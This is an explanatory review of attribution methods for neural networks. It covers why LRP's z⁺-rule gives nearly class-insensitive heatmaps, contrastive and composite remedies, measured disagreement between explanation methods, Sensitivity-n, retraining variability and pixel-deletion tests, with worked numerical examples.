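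This failing is called class insensitivity. A class-insensitive map may still mark pixels that matter to the network, but it can't explain why the network answered "zebra" rather than "elephant". Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the problem to the z⁺-rule never passing on a negative share.

### One matrix per layer

For a given image, the z⁺-rule moves relevance down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix Z. The entry Zᵢⱼ is the fraction of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i in the layer below. No entry is negative, and every column adds up to 1 because the rule conserves relevance. The whole map is a product of these matrices:

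R(pixels) = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

The starting vector v contains the explained logit in the position of its class and zeros elsewhere, so it changes with the class. The matrices depend on the image, because the activations do, but they are the same for every class.

Take layers of two neurons, where each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one:

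Z = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]]

For two opposite classes, each with a logit of 1, the relevance vectors start as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows both vectors at each layer, from the top down, and the angle between them.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Angle |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 23° |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 4.6° |
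| 5 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.4998, 0.5002) | 0.04° |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two scores by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so after five layers a difference of 1 has shrunk to 0.00032. If the logits were 10 and 6, the final maps would be about (5, 5) and (3, 3). Programs usually rescale a map before drawing it, which makes the two heatmaps look the same.

### The shrinking cone

The product of the five matrices is close to a rank-1 matrix, which is a matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. Such a matrix has the form cγᵀ, where γᵀ is a row of numbers. For any starting vector v,

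cγᵀv = (γᵀv) · c

The part in brackets is a single number, so the result points in the same direction as c or the opposite one. If c adds up to 1, that number is the logit, because the z⁺-rule conserves relevance. In this limit, the class affects only the scale and sign of the map. Sixt and colleagues saw maps flip sign when they randomized only a network's last layer.

"When Explanations Lie" proves a theorem about sequences of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … that have limited size and approach a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product A₁A₂A₃… converges to a rank-1 matrix.

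The proof can be pictured using cones. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has its own pixel map, which is one column of the first matrix. These columns contain no negative numbers, so if we draw them as arrows from the origin, they span a cone within the positive region. Under the z⁺-rule, the map of each second-layer neuron is a weighted average of the first-layer maps, so it lies inside this cone. The second-layer maps span a narrower cone, the third-layer maps lie inside that one, and so on up to the classes. The proof shows that the widest angle between any two columns never grows and, under the conditions of the theorem, shrinks to zero.

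The condition about right angles excludes layers in which two neurons have no inputs in common. If Z were [[1, 0], [0, 1]], each neuron would pass all its relevance to its one input, and the relevance for the two classes would never mix. Similarly, a 1×1 convolution combines the feature maps at each position in the image but doesn't mix positions, so the relevance converges separately at each one. Larger filters overlap and mix neighbouring positions gradually, while a fully connected layer can mix the whole image at once.

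The theorem is about infinite products, but VGG-16 has only 16 weight layers. To estimate the speed of convergence, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, ignoring the spatial extent of the filters. When the matrices were non-negative, their product converged exponentially. After seven multiplications, its columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

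### Measurements on trained networks

The experiments used 200 validation images and three networks. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In one example on VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺-rule to make two maps of the same picture, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, a measure based on its absolute values, was 0.000371.

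They then compared the map for each image's correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the z⁺-rule and the other methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. An SSIM near 1 means that the choice of class made almost no difference to the map. A low SSIM is harder to interpret because noise could also cause it. This comparison avoids the main objections to randomization tests because it does not change the trained weights.

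Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence to find where in the network information about the class is lost. They replaced the relevance at one layer with random numbers, propagated it down, and repeated this with different random numbers. At each layer below, they computed the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, giving 1,000 paths in total.

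All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, reached a similarity of at least 0.99 in at least one network. For the z⁺-rule on the six-layer network, the median similarity was above 0.999999, so convergence doesn't require a very deep network. PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP that multiplies the weights by patterns estimated from data, also converged in the experiments, though more slowly, but Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that it must.

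They suggest three reasons why few people had noticed that these rules give almost the same map for every class. When nobody knows the true map, people can easily blame the network for an odd one. The standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a map that highlights every object looks correct. And some applications don't need class-specific maps. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, small local features are enough to predict the disease, and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

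The theorem doesn't determine what the common direction looks like. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes that it resembles the input image. The paper groups the z⁺-rule with guided backpropagation as methods that filter out negative terms during the backward pass. For a random network with one very wide hidden layer, it proves that such a method approximately reproduces the input. Neurons whose weights point away from the image are inactive, and the weights of the remaining neurons point partly towards it. Adding those weights with positive coefficients cancels most of their components in other directions.

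This account also covers guided backpropagation, whose backward pass isn't linear, so the matrix theorem doesn't apply to it. Zheng and colleagues present the account as a better explanation than convergence to rank 1 and report that it predicts experimental results more accurately. For the z⁺-rule, though, the two explanations seem compatible, because convergence explains why the classes share a direction and alignment explains why the resulting map looks like a clean drawing of the object.

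### Why negative relevance matters

LRP-0 also multiplies matrices, but they can contain negative entries. Suppose each neuron in the two-neuron example passes 120% of its relevance to the neuron below it and −20% to the other one:

Z = [[1.2, −0.2], [−0.2, 1.2]]

The columns still add up to 1, but each layer now multiplies the difference between the scores by 1.4. After five layers, the scores are about (3.19, −2.19) for the first class and (−2.19, 3.19) for the second. The maps have moved apart because a negative share can take a vector outside the cone. They also have the noise typical of LRP-0, because large scores of opposite sign must cancel to give a total of 1.

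DeepLIFT provides a more direct test of whether negative relevance makes the difference. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative relevance that passes through a negative weight is added to the positive relevance, and vice versa. Sixt and colleagues built a version without this exchange. Positive and negative relevance then each had their own chain of matrices, and the method converged as the theory predicted. Negative relevance therefore has to be able to offset positive relevance as both pass down through the network, and merely recording it is not enough.

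LRP-αβ with β above zero allows some of this. Suppose the two neurons in the example stand for two groups of similar neurons, positive contributions still divide 60 to 40, and negative contributions come equally from both groups. Each layer then multiplies the difference between the groups by 0.2·α. With α = 2 and β = 1, the factor is 0.4, and five layers still reduce (1, 0) to about (0.505, 0.495). With α = 5 and β = 4, the factor is 1, so the maps for different classes stay different.

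The trained networks behaved in roughly the same way. LRP-αβ still converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. At α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. Raising α and β therefore brings back the problem that separating the contributions was meant to solve.

Occlusion doesn't have this problem because it has no backward pass. It measures each class's logit directly, so if covering the zebra lowers the "zebra" logit and raises the "African elephant" logit, the two maps have opposite signs there. Two classes get the same occlusion map only if covering each square changes both logits by the same amount. Sixt and colleagues exclude occlusion and other black-box methods from their criticism on these grounds and don't report measurements for them. They also exclude Grad-CAM and methods that average ordinary gradients,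 such as integrated gradients.

### Subtracting the common part

Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy before anyone had identified the convergence. Their contrastive LRP computes a second map for "everything except this class" and subtracts it:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

In one version, the second map starts from the same logit, divided equally among all the other classes. In the other version, it starts from the explained class, with the signs of that class's last-layer weights reversed. The first and second maps have the same total relevance, so subtracting the second from the first removes most of what they share. For the photographs of zebras and elephants, the resulting maps showed only the animal whose class was being explained.

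Another experiment used a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a toyshop. Plain LRP gave almost identical maps for eight neurons in the first fully connected layer. The contrastive maps highlighted different toys, such as a lion for one neuron and a panda for another. Gu and colleagues then replaced the highest-scoring patch in each map with average colours. A neuron's activation often fell most when they replaced the patch from its own map, which is good evidence that the small differences between LRP maps contain real information.

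The differences are very small, however. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the second class's map from the first after five layers leaves (0.00032, 0) once the negative score is set to zero. Rescaling turns this into a clear heatmap, but 99.97% of the original relevance is gone. After ten layers, the remainder would be about one ten-millionth, close to the rounding error of the arithmetic neural networks commonly use. Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive LRP makes maps more class-sensitive but object that the underlying convergence remains. They make the same objection to a contrastive form of Excitation Backprop, which introduces negative values only in the last layer, so the maps would converge again if there were more fully connected layers below it.

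The measured benefit was also uneven. In ImageNet validation images, Gu and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest score and recorded how much the activation for the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
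| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The improvement over plain LRP was at least 25% on AlexNet but only about 4% to 5% on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16, although its maps also depend little on the class. When a photograph shows one object, a method can find an important patch without using the class being explained, so this test is a poor measure of class sensitivity.

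Inactive ReLUs and max-pooling selections can explain why some pixels get zero relevance for every class, but not why the remaining pixels get the same relative scores. Gu and colleagues instead attributed the similar maps entirely to these two factors, which determine which neurons can receive any relevance and are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the comparison with LRP-0 supports them, because LRP-0 is subject to the same inactive neurons and pooling selections but doesn't converge.

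### Composite rules as a remedy

Composite LRP doesn't use the z⁺-rule in the fully connected layers, where it would mix relevance across the whole image. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show a picture of a cat and a dog for which uniform LRP rules gave similar maps for both classes. The composite maps put positive relevance on the chosen animal and could mark the other as evidence against that class. VGG-16 had learned to distinguish the two even though each training image had only one label.

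Their measurements support the example. The table gives the average share of positive relevance that falls inside the box around the object. The first row shows the share for a map with equal scores everywhere.

| Method | PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal scores | 0.322 | 0.547 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.403 | 0.699 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2 | 0.452 | 0.706 |
| LRP-0 | 0.480 | 0.632 |
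| Composite LRP, four versions | 0.504–0.539 | 0.690–0.714 |

Composite LRP clearly did better than the z⁺-rule on PASCAL VOC, where photographs often contain several classes of object. On ImageNet, where each photograph has boxes for only one class, the two were about equal by this measure, though composite LRP did better on small objects. We would expect this difference between the datasets if the z⁺-rule highlights every object regardless of class and composite LRP picks out the object of the class being explained.

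Sixt and colleagues don't dispute that composite maps can change on VGG-16, but they object that the upper layers can only make whole regions stronger or weaker. In their measurements, relevance didn't converge in the fully connected layers, but with LRP-αβ it began to converge as soon as it reached the convolutional layers. By the time it reaches the pixels, the detail within each region is nearly fixed.

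For example, suppose the rules in the lower layers always divide the relevance of a cat's region into 70% for the eyes and 30% for the fur. If the region gets 10 units for "Persian cat", the eyes get 7 and the fur gets 3. If it gets 6 units for "tiger cat", the eyes get 4.2 and the fur gets 1.8. The eyes get the same share in both maps, even if the network recognises a tiger cat mainly by its stripes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe one of their composite maps as highlighting the fur pattern that activates "Tiger Cat". Supporting that reading would require showing that the fur gets a smaller share when the map of the same animal is computed for another kind of cat. The box measurements can't show this, because they cover only how much relevance falls on the object, not where on it.

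According to Sixt and colleagues, the remedy doesn't work on ResNet-50, even for whole regions. This network averages each feature map over all positions before its single fully connected layer, so every position starts the backward pass with the same gradient vector. The last convolutional layers use a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few overlapping filters are enough to mix information across most of it.

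Binder, Weber and colleagues partly defend composite LRP by arguing that trained lower layers rightly preserve some structure. But this doesn't explain why two different sets of relevance at the same position should produce the same detail in the layers below. The cosine measurements showed this convergence with all the weights still trained, and LRP-0 doesn't show it in the same networks.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) obtained a worse result for LRP-SPAF, a preset that appears to be a composite rule, since its full name indicates a sequence of rules that includes the flat rule. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, they simulated a programming error that accidentally resets some of a model's weights by running the cascading randomization test on VGG-16. LRP-SPAF, Deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution were all insensitive to the weights of the higher layers. The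 researchers concluded that such methods might not be effective for finding this kind of fault, and they cited the theorem by Sixt and colleagues as the explanation.

For a network like VGG-16, a composite map is therefore reasonable evidence of which object supported which class, but much weaker evidence of which details of that object did.

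## How far attribution methods differ in measurements

Two maps can have their highest scores on the same pixels but differ in the order of those pixels, or in which ones count against the class. Anyone measuring disagreement has to decide which of these differences matter. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

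All but one of the 25 people thought that scores weren't comparable across methods, since LIME returns the weights of a fitted linear model while others return Shapley values. Instead, they compared the top features (usually the first 5 to 10), their order and their signs. Many also checked which of two particular features mattered more, such as salary or credit score in a loan decision.

### Six measures of agreement

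Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them use only the top k features of each map, ranked by the size of the score without its sign:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the k features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the fraction that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the fraction that appear in both lists with the same sign.
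- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The remaining two measures apply to any set of features the user selects. They are Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the fraction of feature pairs that have the same order in both maps.

Suppose two methods score six patches of a dog photograph as follows.

| Patch | Map A | Map B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
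|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eye | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Nose | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Ear | −5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Collar | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Grass | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Sky | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

With k = 4, the two lists share the eye, the nose and the ear. The eye has the same position and sign in both lists, while the ear matches only in position and the nose only in sign. The next table gives all six measures, along with the average for two random rankings with random signs.

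| Measure | Maps A and B | Random rankings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feature agreement | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Sign agreement | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation, all six patches | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all six patches | 0.73 | 0.50 |

A feature agreement of 0.75 is barely above chance, because two lists of four patches out of six must share at least two. The rank correlation of 0.60 is calculated without signs, so it doesn't reflect the conflict over the ear. If we keep the signs, the ear drops to last place in map A and the correlation falls to 0.37.

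### Tables, text and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs for many combinations of features. They didn't test LRP or occlusion by name, but gradient × input is the same as LRP-0 in a ReLU network, and LIME and KernelSHAP, like occlusion, remove features and measure how the output changes.

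One of the study's datasets, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted whether a commercial program would rate a defendant as high-risk. For a ReLU network with four hidden layers, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, for every model tested with them. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second.

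Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures on COMPAS. Chance explains at least part of that. With k = 5 and seven features, two random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two lists can have less than 0.6. Chance also complicates the comparison with a dataset of German loan applicants, where Krishna and colleagues found stronger disagreement. The German dataset has 20 features, so random rankings would have an average rank agreement of 1/20 there, compared with 1/7 on COMPAS.

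Rank agreement on COMPAS also fell as k grew. This drop is more informative, because random rankings have the same average rank agreement at every k. The methods evidently agreed more about the first few features than about the later ones.

The text model was an LSTM, a network that reads words in order and keeps a running memory, trained to sort news sentences by topic. With k = 11, a quarter of the average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as disagreement over more than 90% of the top features. If two methods pick the same eleven words in the same order, except that one puts the other's first word last, the remaining ten each move up a place and rank agreement is zero. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

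*Order in the Court* (2021) reports a similar result for other methods on text, including LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and attention weights. In most cases, none of them agreed by rank correlation. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* attributes some of the disagreement to the measure and recommends the Pearson correlation instead. Pearson seems sensible for long texts and images, where most features have scores near zero and the order of those features hardly matters.

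The image experiment used ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each photograph, and they agreed closely:

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---:|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |

The gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Other pairs of gradient-based methods had similarly low correlations. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely a method divides the image.

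The size of the features may explain the difference in agreement, but the experiment changed the methods as well. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods, and they scored segments that follow the outlines of objects. A photograph usually has only a few such segments. Integrated gradients estimates each pixel's share of the output, while SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. If pixel values are centred on zero, multiplying a gradient by them reverses its sign at about half the pixels. The signed correlation could then be near zero even if the two methods used identical gradients. This doesn't explain why gradient × input and integrated gradients, which agreed on COMPAS, also disagreed here. The erratic gradients of deep networks are a more likely cause of that disagreement.

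### What people do when explanations conflict

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, five pairs of conflicting or partly conflicting explanations for predictions on COMPAS. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations correlated best, so the explanations for a typical defendant probably disagreed more.

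Participants relied on KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and on gradient × input in 7.0% of the conflicts that involved that method. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, another third appealed to intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky because someone who chooses the more natural-looking explanation might miss a fault that the other one reveals. For example, one participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data.

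The researchers also asked 19 practitioners about their everyday work, and 14 had encountered disagreements. Of these, seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used measures of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore represents 12 of 14 people. The figure is still plausible, because the field has no accepted way to resolve such disagreements.

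### Removing many features at once

Agreement between two maps doesn't show whether either matches the model. Ancona and colleagues compare each map with the model's output instead, using Sensitivity-n. None of their methods satisfies it exactly for every n in a nonlinear model, so they measure how closely the summed scores of n features follow the change in output when all n are removed together:

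ρₙ = correlation, over groups S of n features, between Σᵢ∈S Rᵢ and f(x) − f(x with S set to zero)

A function with three inputs shows why the result depends on n:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2·x₃ at (1, 1, 1)

Either x₁ or x₂ is enough to produce 1 unit of output, and x₃ adds 0.2. Occlusion gives the three inputs scores of 0, 0 and 0.2. LRP-0 gives the same scores if the bias keeps its share of the relevance. Integrated gradients gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

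| Removed | Fall in output | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of integrated gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Occlusion has a correlation of 1 for single inputs and −1 for pairs, while integrated gradients has the reverse. The reversal is less extreme for real images because they have far more possible groups. A correlation of 1 doesn't mean the sums are correct. In two cases in the table, integrated gradients predicts a fall of 0.7 when the output falls by 0.2.

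Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random groups of n features for each n, from one feature to about 80% of all features, and averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset. They encoded pixels from −1 to 1, so removing a pixel turned it mid-grey. Single-feature occlusion had a perfect correlation at n = 1, as it must, and its correlation fell as n grew in every experiment. In simple networks, the correlation stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for measuring the joint effect of many.

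The methods' results also depended on the network:

| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU | LRP-ε matched gradient × input |
| Digits, fully connected, tanh | Gradient × input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did |
| Digits, sigmoid or softplus | LRP-ε failed |
| Photographs, Inception v3 | Gradient-based methods, including LRP-ε, often got the sign wrong |
| Film reviews, shallow network | All methods agreed, with almost perfect correlation for nearly every n |
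| Film reviews, LSTM | DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and gave poor results |

The shallow network for film reviews behaved almost like a linear model, with each word contributing independently. The LSTM multiplies activations together, which DeepLIFT's standard rule doesn't handle. LRP-ε also needs an adjusted rule for these multiplications, but Ancona and colleagues cite work in which such a rule gave interesting results on LSTMs.

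These tests removed pixels at random positions, which left the photographs covered in grey specks. A square of the same area can remove a whole eye or wheel, so a method that does well on random groups of 1,000 pixels may do worse on a connected region of that size.

The failure with sigmoid and softplus probably comes from the factor that LRP-ε uses at each neuron, which is the ratio of the neuron's output to its total input. For both functions, this ratio becomes very large when the input is near zero. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU whose output at zero is about 0.69. Its factor is about 70 at an input of 0.01 and about −69 at −0.01, although its slope at 0.01 is only about 0.5. A tiny change in a neuron's input can therefore reverse the sign of a very large message. The networks classified between 98.1% and 98.8% of the test digits correctly, so poor accuracy doesn't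 explain the failure.

Only ε limits the factor, which can reach almost 700 for softplus with ε = 0.001. ReLU and tanh output zero at zero, so their factors never exceed 1. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by first subtracting the neuron's output for the reference input. With a reference of zero, the softplus factor at 0.01 becomes (0.698 − 0.693)/0.01, or about 0.5.

### LRP and occlusion on the same image

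Ancona and colleagues also show maps for photographs, made with Inception v3. The LRP-ε map, like those from the other gradient-based methods, varies much more from pixel to pixel than the maps made by covering squares. Some of this difference arises because covering a square gives one measurement for the whole region, which can't show differences between its pixels.

Suppose two neighbouring squares each contain four pixels. LRP gives the pixels in the first square scores of 5, −4, 6 and −5, which add up to 2, and those in the second 3, −3, 4 and −3, which add up to 1. Covering the first square lowers the logit by 2, and covering the second lowers it by 1, so the two methods agree about the squares. But if the occlusion map assigns 2 to every pixel in the first square and 1 to every pixel in the second, the rank correlation between the two maps over the eight pixels is zero. A fair comparison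 requires adding up the LRP scores within each square first. Any remaining difference then reflects the propagation rule or how the model responds as the square fades out, and not just the resolution.

Even at the same resolution, one map can highlight edges while the other highlights whole regions. The example here is again the row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, and the network that adds up ReLU(2a − b) for each pair of neighbours. The table gives the scores of the four middle pixels, where occlusion sets one pixel at a time to zero.

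| Pixel | Brightness | LRP-0 | Occlusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inside the dark area | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last before the jump | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| First after the jump | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Inside the bright area | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Blacking out the pixel inside the bright area raises one neuron from 4 to 8 and lowers the next from 4 to 0, so the output doesn't change. Occlusion therefore scores only the jump in brightness, while LRP-0 also scores the areas on either side. The rank correlation over these four pixels is still 0.95, so two methods can correlate highly and still differ in this way. Other filters or wider occluding squares would produce other patterns.

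The methods can disagree in a similar way about an object and its context. If a network can recognise a boat from either the hull or the water, covering only one of them leaves the network's score unchanged, so occlusion assigns zero relevance to both. The z⁺-rule can divide the relevance between them. Its map would show that the network uses context, even though the occlusion map would show that the network doesn't need it.

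In medical imaging, too, the measure affects how similar two maps seem. Stefani and colleagues compared maps of chest X-rays with human gaze. They used the Pearson correlation as well as the Jensen–Shannon and chi-square similarities, which compare how two maps distribute their total score. Suppose one map gives four regions 26%, 24%, 26% and 24% of its total, and another gives them 26%, 26%, 24% and 24%. The maps overlap by 98%, but their Pearson correlation is zero. The high overlap would be of little help to a doctor looking for the most suspicious region. The chest X-ray study didn't include occlusion, so it doesn't measure how far LRP and occlusion differ.

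### The same method on equally accurate models

Retraining a network can also change a map. Many models can reach nearly the same accuracy on a task while working differently, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes the maps from four methods, including LRP and occlusion.

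The researchers trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random factors, which were the starting weights, the order of the training data, the neurons that dropout switched off, or all three. From each pool, they kept the models whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For pairs of models that gave an input the same class, they calculated what fraction of the top-scoring features the two models' attribution maps shared, for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%.

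On tabular data, different starting weights usually led to less overlap than different data orders or dropout patterns. The difference was smaller for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. LRP and occlusion followed the same general pattern as the gradient. For the images, widening the accuracy margin hardly affected the overlap, so including less accurate models didn't cause the variation.

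Two random maps would share 10% of their top tenth on average, whether that tenth contained six values or about 307, as in a CIFAR-10 picture. Apicella and colleagues suggest that coincidental overlap is more likely for images because their top 10% contains more values, but a larger number makes the overlap less variable without raising its average.

The study compares each method's maps across retrained models, but it doesn't compare LRP with occlusion on the same model. It therefore doesn't show whether retraining or switching methods changes a map more. Answering that would require both comparisons on the same images, with the same number of top pixels, k. For example, if LRP maps from two models shared 40% of their top pixels, and LRP and occlusion maps from one model shared 35%, switching methods would change the top pixels only slightly more than retraining with a new random seed.

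The two kinds of variation also have different meanings. If two models' occlusion maps differ, the models respond differently to the covered regions, so both maps can be right. Models that agree on one image may disagree on others. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two of the models with similar accuracy chose different classes. Apicella and colleagues advise anyone who averages maps over several models to report how much the maps varied, for instance by showing how often each feature was among the top k. Averaging in this way helps show what the data support, but the average map doesn't explain the particular model in use.

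### Unreliable methods or different questions

Krishna and colleagues worry that people may be relying on misleading explanations. They suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation, so different methods produce different false ones. In their experiments, the methods disagreed at least about as much for the neural network as for logistic regression.

Logistic regression also provides the best evidence against this as a general explanation. Its logit is a weighted sum, so nothing in it is hard to disentangle. The gradient ranks features by weight, while gradient × input ranks them by weight times value. Both describe the model correctly, but they disagreed strongly on it too. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties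 one prefers. One participant in the online study reasoned similarly, and would have chosen between methods according to whether the comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour mattered more.

That accounts for much of the measured disagreement, but a map that matches its method's definition can still fail to answer the user's question. LRP-ε follows its formula exactly on a softplus network, but a score that flips between 70 and −69 times the incoming signal is unlikely to answer any question a user has. Wrong signs on Inception v3 are also a problem if someone reads them as the effect of removing pixels. Sensitivity-n can detect some of these failures.

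*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. After such training, agreement is no longer independent evidence that the maps are right, because the developer trained the model to produce it.

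## Scoring maps by deleting pixels

Sensitivity-n checks the sizes of a map's scores against the model's output. Pixel flipping, a more widely used test of faithfulness, needs only their order. If a map ranks pixels by how much the network relies on them, deleting the top-ranked pixels should make the class score fall quickly. Bach and colleagues first did this by flipping the pixels of binary images, hence the name. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs:

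1. Compute the map and rank the patches of the image from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Record the network's output for the intact image.
3. Replace the top-ranked patch with a fill and record the output again.
4. Leave that patch covered, replace the next one, and continue down the ranking.
5. Plot the output against the number of deleted patches and take the area under the curve.

The area is simply the average of the recorded outputs, and a lower one is better. Samek and colleagues report the average drop instead, so in their version higher is better:

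AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ), for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions and L is the total number of deletions. The final score is the average over many images.

The test used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. Each deletion filled a 9-by-9-pixel square with random colours, and 100 deletions covered 15.7% of the image. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, ahead of deconvolution and gradient maps. On SUN397, gradient maps scored lower than deleting squares in random order.

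Samek and colleagues argue that the test doesn't depend on conservation, so it gives LRP no artificial advantage. That seems right, but the main comparison used only one fill. In an appendix, they tried four fills with LRP maps on SUN397. Blurring the top-ranked squares or giving them average colours lowered the score slowly, while random colours lowered it much faster. Random colours remove more information, but they also make the image stranger, and either could explain the faster drop. To help separate the two effects, they also deleted the squares in the opposite order.

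### Deleting from the top or from the bottom

If the least influential patches are deleted first, a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the output curve is better. This order can favour a different map from the one favoured by deleting the most influential patches first.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into four patches, showing the left eye, the right eye, the nose and some grass. The network adds 6 to the logit if both eyes are visible and 4 if the nose is visible, so the intact image scores 10. Map A ranks the patches left eye, nose, right eye, grass. Map B ranks them nose, left eye, right eye, grass.

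| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs, most influential first | 10, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Outputs, least influential first | 10, 10, 4, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 4, 4, 0 |
| Average (higher is better) | 4.8 | 5.6 |

Map A does better in the first order because covering just one eye lowers the output by 6 units. Map B does better in the second because the nose alone adds 4 units, while one eye alone adds nothing. A map does well at deletion from the top if its top-ranked patches are ones the network needs, and at deletion from the bottom if they are useful when little else is left.

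Map B ranks the patches by Shapley value, which is 4 for the nose and 3 for each eye. Map A comes from a search that at each step covers the patch that lowers the output most. No ranking can beat Map A's average of 2.8, but it ranks the nose between the two eyes, even though the eyes play identical roles. So the map with the best deletion score isn't necessarily the best explanation.

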